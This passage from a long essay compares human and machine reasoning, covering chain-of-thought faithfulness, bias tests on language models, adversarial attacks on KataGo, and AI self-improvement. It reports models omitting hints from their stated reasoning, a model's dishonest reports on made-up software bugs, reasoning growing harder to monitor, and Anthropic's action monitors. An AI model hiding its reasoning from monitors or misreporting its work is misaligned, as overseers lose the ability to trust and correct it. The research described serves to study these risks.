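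A chain of thought is often compared to inner speech, the silent talk that many people notice when they think. Both proceed one word at a time and keep earlier results available. But a chain of thought is written out in full, so it may be closer to thinking aloud. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children first talk themselves through a task out loud and later do so silently. Engineers attempt a similar change when they train models to drop their written steps.

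The J-space is another candidate for inner speech, since it contains unspoken words that affect what the model does next. But inner speech can form sentences, and nobody has shown that the J-space does. The lens shows only an unordered list of words, so if the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell how the model relates them. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name.

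Nanda doesn't expect people to be able to rely on chains of thought forever, because larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If this trend continues, a far more capable system might do very difficult work while leaving a shorter, less informative record than today's models do.

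### Training better self-reports

When people explain their own reasons, they get almost none of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for good intuition, because nobody can tell a shopper what really decided their choice. Machines have an advantage because researchers can plant a concept in a model or trace how it did a calculation, then compare its report with what happened and train it to report more accurately.

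In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as apartments, giving each feature a weight that the researchers had picked at random. The training examples showed only the choices, but the models could still describe the weights fairly accurately. Training them to report some weights correctly also improved their reports about other decisions. Common-sense theories about how people choose apartments can't explain this accuracy, because the weights were random.

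A model may be unable to report processes that never reach its workspace, such as the two paths it uses to add numbers. The experiment with line lengths suggests that what a model can report may change, since a count that it normally used automatically became reportable on request. But a count is a single result. To report a whole procedure, the model would need to represent how its own layers produced that result, and it may have no use for such a representation unless training rewards it.

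Ordinary training for correct answers doesn't seem to be enough to make a model report its reasoning fully. When Chen and colleagues trained a model further with reinforcement learning on difficult problems, it mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The reward depended on the answer, so the model could earn it without giving a full account.

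Training a model's reports can also change the reasoning they describe. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections on the principles that applied. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on reports about software bugs that an AI agent had made up. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the ethical concepts that training had added to the J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

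This is encouraging if the trainers want the model to reason according to the principles it states. It also means a report can become accurate because the reasoning has changed to match it, so researchers would have to trace the mechanism again after training. Where they can't trace it, they can only reward explanations for sounding right, which is the kind of feedback people already get on their explanations of their own reasoning.

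## Whether machines make human errors

Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method, much as people misdescribe their own reasons. The analogy of behaviour, the idea that machines make the same mistakes as people, depends on many matches like this one. Language models have sometimes shown them, but some of the best disappeared in the next generation of models. To judge whether a far more capable system would share an error, we need to know what causes the error.

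### Three causes of human error

Some human mistakes come from limited computation. Anchoring may be one of these, if people stop adjusting an estimate when more thought isn't worth the effort. People pick up other mistakes from those around them, and a language model can do the same by imitating human text. Still other mistakes come from human biology and evolution, because people get tired, hold only a few items in working memory, and see optical illusions due to how their visual system interprets light.

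Like people, a machine has limited computation, so it can make the errors this causes without copying anyone. It has no such reason to share the errors that come from human biology. A neural network doesn't get tired, but a language model might still write that it needs a break, because people write this.

Models can pick up human biases at more than one stage of training. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* cites work by Osborne and colleagues that lists biased training text and human annotators' judgements among the "entry points" for these biases. Models' judgements can also be very close to people's. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ChatGPT and human participants answered the same questions about decisions that someone had reached by intuition or by deliberation. Both preferred deliberation, and GPT-4's average ratings differed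 from the participants' by only 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. The researchers think the models learned this preference from their training text.

A model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem might have had too little computation to check its answer, or it might have copied people who made the same mistake. Experimenters can distinguish these causes by changing one factor at a time. Letting the model take more steps should reduce errors caused by limited computation, but it may not help with imitated errors, which should depend on the training text.

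### Reflection tests on successive models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave ten OpenAI models 150 problems based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test that includes the bat-and-ball problem. They used new problems because the models had probably seen the originals. There were three types, and their preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), gives examples:

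- A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but 40 cents is the tempting answer.
- Seven people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. Four people need 7 hours for 4 jackets, not 4 hours.
- A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, not 30.

The researchers also tested 455 people, who each answered one problem of each type.

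| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The earliest models rarely made the mistake people make, because they hardly understood the questions. GPT-1 answered one with "a lot". As models improved, they began to make it, and davinci-003 made it more often than people did. ChatGPT, which came later, almost never made it.

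Written reasoning explains part of the change. The ChatGPT models usually worked through the problem in writing before answering, while davinci-003 gave a short answer. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong fell from 80% to 29%. The share that were correct rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often chose a bad method or misapplied a good one.

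But ChatGPT did well even without written reasoning. When the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 still got 88% right and GPT-3.5's accuracy didn't reliably change, so their fast component had improved. This might be less impressive than it sounds, since a model can solve the camera problem with a template: subtract the difference from the total and halve the result. After 30 solved examples of this type, davinci-003 went from 0% to 78% correct. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that the training data may have included enough similar puzzles for some models to answer from memory. De Neys's control version, in which the bat simply costs $1, would be a useful check, because a model that had only learned the template might wrongly answer 5 cents.

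Memorised templates are a weaker explanation of the results on 50 trick questions with false assumptions, because the questions had too little in common for a single formula to solve them. One asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. The researchers counted "Antoni Gaudí" as the human error only if the model correctly located the church when asked separately. Davinci-003 made the human error on 72% of the questions, and GPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

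Imitation of people seems a poor explanation for davinci-003's errors on the reflection problems. The model gave the tempting wrong answer much more often than people do, and text about such puzzles usually explains the right answer. Limited computation fits better, because writing out its reasoning helped the model, and later models recognized the problems well enough to answer correctly without that step. On this reading, the resemblance to human error was real but disappeared as models improved.

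Other tests found a weaker match between human and machine errors. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the models' wrong answers didn't show the bias that the task was meant to produce. GPT-3.5 showed human biases most often, but in only 21.7% of cases. Those models are old, but the result shows that an error rate can't establish that a machine reasons like a person, because two reasoners could each get half the questions wrong without ever giving the same wrong answer.

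*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On Wason's card task, the models beat the human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But on questions about word frequency, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the classic version, people judge whether a letter appears more often at the start of words or in third place. They overestimate how many words start with the letter because those words come to mind more easily. A language model could instead make this mistake because it processes text as tokens, without direct access to the letters inside them.

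### When believable content helps

Reflection tests use arithmetic problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Content effects occur when people's knowledge of a subject interferes with their logic, as in the belief bias that Evans and colleagues measured. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested for these effects with simple inferences, syllogisms and Wason's card task, varying whether the content agreed with the logic.

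Models, like people, were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the correct answer. The models' confidence in their answers was also related to how long people took to respond. But on the card task, the large models did much better than people, who had their own pattern of mistakes. The models therefore resembled people most on problems where an answer could draw on what is usually true.

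The models' content effects may come from imitating human errors, but they could arise even if no human writer had ever reasoned badly. Most conclusions in ordinary text are believable, so a model trained on that text can predict it better by favoring believable conclusions. People also save effort by trusting what they already know. Both would then be using a shortcut that works in ordinary life but fails on puzzles that test whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is true.

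Newer evidence suggests that extra reasoning corrects some biases but not others. It can make the strongest current models less sensitive to how a choice is presented, but it didn't remove the blind spot for specious numbers described in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Neither result concerns syllogisms, but they suggest that a content effect should shrink if a model has learned to check validity separately from truth, and may survive if nothing prompts it to check.

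### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak play

Machines also make mistakes that no human expert would make. The clearest case is KataGo, the Go program whose superhuman versions lost to opponents that researchers had trained to beat it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

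The attackers in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query its network at any position but couldn't see its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

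The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. The danger develops slowly and visibly, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its estimate fell from 91% to under 1%, rose above 99%, and then swung again before it lost the ring.

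Human amateurs beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

In an *Ars Technica* article about go, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, gives a plausible explanation for why the network misjudges ring-shaped groups. He thinks it judges a group by something like walking along it in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and judges the group to be much safer than it is. He estimates that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of positions from natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a harder method.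 The explanation is a conjecture, though the researchers found that a few channels in one layer of the network responded very differently when they broke the ring by changing a single stone.

### Why more search did not fix it

Search helped KataGo surprisingly little against the attacker. It lost 97.3% of its games with 4,096 simulations per move, which is more than it needs to play much better than the best human players. It still lost 72% with 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

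To prevent the capture, the search has to find it early enough. Until a line of play reaches the capture, the network evaluates the line's final position and rates the ring as safe. If the search tried three plausible moves at each turn, 4,096 simulations could cover every line about 7.6 moves deep, since 3^7.6 is roughly 4,200, and 10 million could cover about 14.7 moves. Multiplying the number of simulations by more than 2,000 therefore doesn't even double the depth. Real searches follow some lines much further than others, but here the network's outputs determine which lines the search follows, and they don't direct it toward threats to a group rated as safe.

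A human player who had just lost a ring could correct the mistake with a verbal rule, such as following the ring round once and stopping at the starting point. KataGo's slow component can't use such a rule, because it only explores moves and averages the network's evaluations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. A reasoner with a more flexible slow component might also learn to do so.

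### Three attempts to repair the network

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

From December 2022, KataGo's official training started a small share of practice games from positions with dangerous rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo became very good at beating the original attacker, but retrained attackers using slightly different rings beat it again. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations, although its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Another got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which a rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations but did less well against deeper search.

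In the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version beat the attackers it had trained against, but its training didn't generalise well to slightly different rings. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train on.

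The researchers thought the weakness might come from the local processing in KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. For the third defence, they replaced that network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly, but it had the same weakness.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
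|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| No defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Official network of May 2024, trained on rings | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

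These defences made attacks harder, and the 4% result shows that search can protect against a particular attacker. But nobody produced a version that withstood every new attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained only against opponents that share its blind spot gets little practice at exploiting it. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or letting the program update its defence during an attack.

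According to KataGo's training site, its practice games began moving to stronger and more efficient transformer networks in August 2026. There seems to be no published test of these networks against ring attacks. The earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem, but the program tested then was much weaker, and the new networks may have learned from years of additional ring positions.

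None of the three causes of human error fully explains KataGo's error. KataGo learned from its own games, so it didn't copy the mistake from people, and it has no biology. Limited computation is part of the explanation, but a person with far less computation avoids the trap. The main cause is a gap in what training rewarded. The error is still functionally similar to human error, because people also rely on cues that usually work, and KataGo's attacker creates what Evans and Stanovich would call a hostile environment. But hardly any human player would rely on the cue that fails here.

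### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect this pattern. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

Suppose system A scores 9 at mathematics and 3 at handling objects, while system B scores 6 and 7. If the two skills count equally, B leads by 6.5 to 6. If mathematics counts for 70%, A leads by 7.2 to 6.3. The ranking therefore depends on how someone chooses to weight the skills.

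Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same mechanisms. AI is strange in their sense because engineers built it with a different architecture, for different goals, and without the evolutionary history that we share even with octopuses. A machine that reaches human results through different mechanisms should fail in different cases than humans do.

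Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after a change to the image too small for a person to see. They prefer the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Critics have instead taken these errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence, though our mistakes might look silly to a being that didn't share them. So neither a single bizarre error nor an excellent score on one kind of test is enough to show whether a machine has general intelligence.

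This argument works well against careless rankings but is weaker as a forecast. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably remain better than AI at some things for as long as the architectures differ, so they consider a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities much more likely than a system that beats us at virtually everything. But a system could work in strange ways and still be better than people at every task we care about. If A scores 9 and 8 on two tasks and B scores 6 and 7, A is ahead however we weight the tasks. Whether machines will reach that point is an empirical question that we can't settle from the shape of intelligence.

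### What a human test measures in a machine

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring its cognition. Tests made for people rely on patterns in human reasoning. For example, people who do well on a reflection test tend to reason carefully elsewhere, so psychologists can predict much more from a few puzzles. A machine may solve the puzzles in another way, in which case its score predicts little beyond how it will do on similar puzzles.

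Mitchell wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also can't explain what they know. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist found that Hans was watching his questioners for small involuntary movements that told him when to stop. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually failed. His correct answers were good evidence of some ability, but it took a controlled experiment to identify what that ability was.

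Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied this approach to language models in 2024. They took letter puzzles that earlier researchers had used to compare models with people, and rearranged the alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models' performance dropped sharply. The earlier researchers replied that the changed puzzles required careful counting, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it was able to run code. They may be right about the cause, but their reply also supports Mitchell's method, because no one could have learned from the original scores that the models had trouble counting.

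### Gaps that closed within months

Some of machines' odd failures disappear quickly, which is a problem for any argument that relies on them. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC, puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as success. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the leading AI models at the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

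The foundation also reported 99.9% for Astra on the same day, using a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can see of earlier steps. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a model's context. The 37-point gap therefore reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time, and it suggests that much of what Astra still lacked was a good way to keep track of a long task, which people do with working memory.

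This is strong evidence against treating a present weakness as permanent, but weaker evidence that machines are becoming more like people, since a model could learn to solve the environments by methods no person would use. An average score is also a poor guide to how a model performs when an opponent looks for the worst case. KataGo's average play was already far above the human level when the ring attack succeeded, and about 17 months of targeted training hadn't removed the weakness by May 2024.

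### Which errors should persist

As systems improve, errors caused by limited computation should become rare on any fixed set of problems but persist on harder ones, because a reasoner that can follow 10,000 steps will still fail on some problem that needs a million. A superintelligence might never say that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, but still use rough shortcuts on questions that people can't attempt.

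Whether a model learns to repeat human errors depends partly on how its answers are checked during training. In mathematics, training with a proof checker rewards the right answer even if most people believe the wrong one. When people judge the answers, training can preserve their mistakes. If 70% of raters share a false belief and prefer answers that agree with it, raters will choose the false answer over the true one in about 70% of comparisons. A more capable model might predict these preferences more accurately and repeat the mistake more reliably, even if it has also learned the correct answer.

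Errors that come from human biology have no independent reason to appear in a machine, but errors that come from gaps in training do. These are the hardest to predict from human psychology because they depend on what a particular system happened to practise. A shortcut may fail in only one in a thousand naturally occurring cases, but an opponent who knows the exception can create it in every game. Better average performance makes such exceptions rarer but not necessarily harder to exploit. How long such a weakness lasts may depend on whether the system can learn from a single defeat, as a novice can after someone explains the exception, or needs thousands of examples and another round of training.

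## Human limits and motives that a superintelligence need not share

Human players don't make KataGo's mistake, which came from a gap in its training. But people have limits of their own, such as slow neurons, a skull with no room for more brain, and appetites that suited hunter-gatherers. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) tried to separate the features any mind needs from those people have only because of how they evolved. Some of the advantages he predicted for machines now partly exist, while others are still conjecture.

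### Five levels of a mind

Yudkowsky divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one below:

1. Code in a machine, or neurons in a person.
2. Sensory modalities such as vision, which process raw input in fixed stages. The visual system can detect edges and movement from the start, but it has no built-in knowledge of butterflies.
3. Concepts, which a mind forms from experience and stores for reuse. Someone who has seen a few butterflies can recognise another and imagine a blue one.
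4. Thoughts, which combine concepts for a single occasion to build or change a mental image.
5. Deliberation, which strings thoughts together to explain, predict, plan or design.

When Yudkowsky told himself to picture a triangular light bulb, in under a second he saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had turned a flat triangle into a solid, registered that sharp glass cuts people, and rounded the edges without his deciding to do any of this. One thought at the fourth level therefore depended on a lot of unconscious processing at lower levels. This fits Sotala's view that slow reasoning consists of fast steps, and it suggests that those steps are complicated.

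Yudkowsky blamed many failures of early AI on programmers who skipped the lower levels of cognition. They gave a program a symbol called "hamburger" and linked it to other symbols. If someone had renamed all the symbols at random, nobody could have worked out which one used to mean hamburger. He concluded that a machine needs something like senses and should form its own concepts from their input.

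Language models are evidence against part of Yudkowsky's view. They learn from tokens, and the early ones had no senses. Yet Claude can use the concept "spider" to work out a number of legs without writing the word, which is much of what Yudkowsky wanted a concept to do. He may still have been right about symbols that people write by hand, since nobody wrote Claude's concepts that way. But Claude's developers didn't have to build the levels one at a time.

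### Why evolution left room for improvement

Evolution can't plan ahead, and it rarely makes several changes that help only in combination. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution could in principle give one of the spare words a new meaning, but this would alter proteins throughout the organism at once and almost certainly kill it. An engineer making a similar change to a program could update every affected part together.

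Deliberation is also very recent, so the older parts of the brain evolved without it and have had little time to adapt. Yudkowsky therefore expects the human mind to contain a huge number of small refinements but to be badly organised in places, especially where deliberation interacts with the rest of the mind.

He also warns engineers against removing human features too eagerly. Evidence from brain injuries suggests that the brain area that recognises faces also helps people acquire fine visual expertise in other subjects, so even a machine that will never meet anyone might benefit from an equivalent. Similarly, if the small size of human working memory helps people ignore irrelevant information, a machine with a larger working memory would need another way to do that.

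### Serial speed and added hardware

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a half-second thought can involve no more than about 100 sequential steps. Computer chips can do billions of steps a second. The brain compensates by doing an enormous amount in parallel, and a machine that imitates this loses much of its speed advantage. Yudkowsky therefore expected speed to bring the biggest gains in simple, routine reasoning that needs little parallel work.

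Language models already have some of this speed advantage. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, is 30 times faster than a person speaking 2.5 words a second. This ratio is far smaller than the one between chips and neurons because each token takes a full pass through a large network.

Yudkowsky also considers how long a signal takes to cross a system. He measures this in the system's own clock ticks, following the researcher Anders Sandberg. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, or 75 centimetres per tick of one two-hundredth of a second, so a signal can cross the brain in about one tick. At a billion ticks a second, light travels 30 centimetres per tick, so a signal would need at least 1,000 ticks to cross a data centre 300 metres wide. A mind spread across the building could do a great deal of processing in each room before signals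 arrived from the others, which might favour many loosely connected processes over a single workspace like the human one.

Machines can also gain hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold over five million years of human evolution, relative to what one would expect in other primates. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. Developers already use this advantage to train larger networks and run more copies of them. Extra chips let a trained network answer faster or let more copies run, but making the network larger requires more training.

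### Access to one's own workings

People can turn slow reasoning into fast recognition only by practising. Yudkowsky thought a machine might mix the two freely. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov writing a search program that fed straight into his intuitive impression of the board. AlphaZero combines search and intuition closely, but its engineers designed the combination. An AI agent can now write a program during a task, run it and use the result, which is a step toward this mixing. But the agent still has to read the result as text, and its intuitions don't change unless someone retrains it.

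Yudkowsky also proposed giving machines a sense for code. Someone who imagines a ball rolling from A through B to C can see that it has passed B, without recalling any rule about journeys. A machine with a similar sense for programs might see that a loop never ends. He thought this could let it outdo human programmers even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive. Language models have no dedicated sense for code, because they process it as tokens, as they do prose. They have become strong programmers anyway. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code now holds the company back. Training may have given the models something like code perception, but good code alone can't establish that.

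Better introspection is further off. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't observe how a memory forms or why their attention shifted. Yudkowsky expected that a machine could observe and adjust such processes. For now, mostly researchers have this access. They can, for example, replace the concept "spider" with "ant" inside Claude's network. Claude can sometimes name a concept that someone planted in it, but the earlier Claude model that added 36 and 59 misdescribed its own method. A mind that deliberately edits its own reasoning and knows what each edit will do is still conjecture.

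### Self-improvement

Human knowledge grows faster as it accumulates, but the brains that produce it have barely changed. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, each gain also improves whatever is making the gains.

Even strong self-improvement can fizzle out. Suppose an improvement worth 10 points allows another worth 5, then 2.5, and so on. If *g* is the first gain and each later one is a fraction *r* of the one before, the total is

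*g* / (1 − *r*),

or 20 points here. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no fixed limit. Yudkowsky expected the follow-on gains to be small at first, because a weak AI would understand only small parts of itself. He described self-improvement as a result of having a capable AI and warned developers not to treat it as a cheap way to get one.

In 2026, developers have part of this loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided and such a system is "not inevitable". Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not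 work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, so it describes who does the work but not how much faster the work goes.

According to Globaia's summary, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that Anthropic's models are probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. This resembles a stage Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which the AI's contribution matters but people still drive most of the progress.

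Making researchers faster speeds up the whole project by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed if everything else took the same time as before. Estimates of this effect in AI research differ. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the company's claims about its model Mythos, rejects this estimate and guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough.

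### Attention that can divide

A human workspace handles roughly one thing at a time, and LIDA, the software architecture based on global workspace theory, copies this limit. In Sotala's altered version, several streams of attention run at once. He describes how it might predict whether Saudi Arabia will agree to cut oil production:

1. The question brings related facts to mind. One group of attention codelets, the small programs that pick out what matters, promotes Saudi Arabia's finances. Another promotes the causes of the oil price.
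2. In ordinary LIDA, one group would win and the other would lose. Here, any group that passes a threshold gets through.
3. Each successful group receives its own workspace and its own mechanisms for choosing and carrying out actions, so both lines of research go ahead together.
4. Both streams store what they learn in a shared memory. If the finance stream discovers something about oil demand, the price stream can use it at once.
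5. A supervising stream judges how well the others are doing and moves resources between them.

The general idea goes back at least to 2008, when *Multiple Workspaces as an Architecture for Cognition* proposed several shared workspaces for robots, with processes refining the contents in parallel.

Parallel streams suit research better than action, because two streams can read about different subjects at once but can't steer one car in two directions. A system with one body or one bank account would still need a way to settle such conflicts, as LIDA does through competition for a single workspace.

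The supervisor could also become a bottleneck. If 30,000 streams each sent it a 200-word summary every hour, it would receive 6 million words an hour, while a person reading 250 words a minute gets through only 15,000. A machine could read much faster, but it would still have to decide which reports matter, which is the problem attention was supposed to solve. A large system might need layers of supervisors, much as a company has layers of managers.

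The figure of 30,000 is plausible. Raj reports that in August about that many AI agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Copies of one model start out with the same training, but unlike Sotala's streams, they can't use each other's discoveries until they receive them, usually as text. This makes them more like the collective superintelligence Bostrom described than like one mind with divided attention.

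Their supervision also has a different purpose. Their monitors look for harmful behaviour, whereas Sotala's supervisor would look for unproductive research. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reach a person.

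Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to share thoughts, memories and skills directly, in whatever internal form they store them. The distinction between an individual and a group might then be peculiar to humans. He also doubted that many minds would always beat one, since one person's advantage over six chimpanzees is far greater than six people's advantage over one person. If hardware can go into one larger mind, dividing it among many may be a waste. So far, developers have both trained larger models and run many copies of each.

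### Societies of thought

A single chain of thought can also look like the work of a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. They used a language model to detect signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as asking and answering a question or switching point of view. After adjusting for length, they found questions with answers about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, and shifts of perspective about 21 points more often.

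The judge also sorted the text into voices. For one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions and someone who recalled similar reactions. The researchers tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. That accuracy is decent, but those debates had several actual speakers. Nobody knows the right number of voices for a chain of thought, and the judge might find several in any text that contains opposing arguments.

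Better evidence comes from an intervention by Kim and colleagues on a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature in its internal activity that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They then tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's reasoning included more self-questioning and more checks of its work. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

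This shows that the feature matters, but the explanation may not require a society. A note of surprise could prompt the model to check what it has just written, as a person working alone might. The researchers' own analysis is some evidence against this, since it attributed only about a fifth of the effect to checking, backtracking and similar habits. But that estimate depends on how well another language model could spot those habits. Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy only to 23.8%, so the model didn't rely on it much. Similarly, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found that a small model lost little accuracy when it wrote "wait" and "hmm" less often.

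The team also trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting but not conversation. The models still began to question themselves and change perspective. The researchers connect this with the theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. If debate is simply a good way to find mistakes, a superintelligence might use it too. However, these models had already learned from human text, which is full of arguments, so the training may have strengthened a human habit that happened to be useful.

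These voices still have to take turns. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up to the study, compares the output of today's reasoning models to the transcript of a town hall meeting. Sotala's streams would be more like several meetings held at the same time, with a shared record.

### Subject and object

The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan has suggested that the assumption that every thought has a thinker is a human limit. He argues that human cognitive architecture is built to divide reality into a subject, who experiences, and the objects of that experience. He thinks an AI without our biological heritage might overcome this limit, which would make its thought different in quality from ours, not just faster.

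A person has one body, feels pain only in that body, and can't be in two places at once, so people have good reason to treat the boundary between themselves and everything else as basic. A program that can run in thousands of copies, pause for a month or merge two sets of memories has less reason to. Still, a language model trained on human text learns to write "I" from people who take that boundary for granted, so it may adopt the same division even without a body.

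Planning also seems to need some version of the division. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose plan has three steps, A, B and C. Step A is worth taking only if the AI will later take B and C, so it has to treat its own future actions, which it can decide, differently from the weather or another agent's choices, which it can only predict. This requires only a practical distinction between what the planner controls and what it doesn't, so Shanahan's machine could keep that distinction while giving up the belief that reality consists of subjects and objects.

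Copies would blur even the practical version. If one copy takes step A and expects another to take B, it is partly planning and partly predicting. A mind that took this for granted might find some things easier to understand than people do, but it is hard to say which. The suggestion will be difficult to test until someone names a problem that such a mind would solve and a person would not.

### Drives and goals

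Human motives come from evolution too, but they no longer promote survival and reproduction very well. The sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, but people don't experience it as a desire to have children, and they use contraception without feeling that it defeats the purpose of sex. People also crave food that harms them and get bored by work they want to finish.

Yudkowsky describes a tidier goal system for a machine. It values a few final outcomes for their own sake and everything else only as a means to them. The desirability of an action is

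its own value + the sum of (probability × value) over its expected results.

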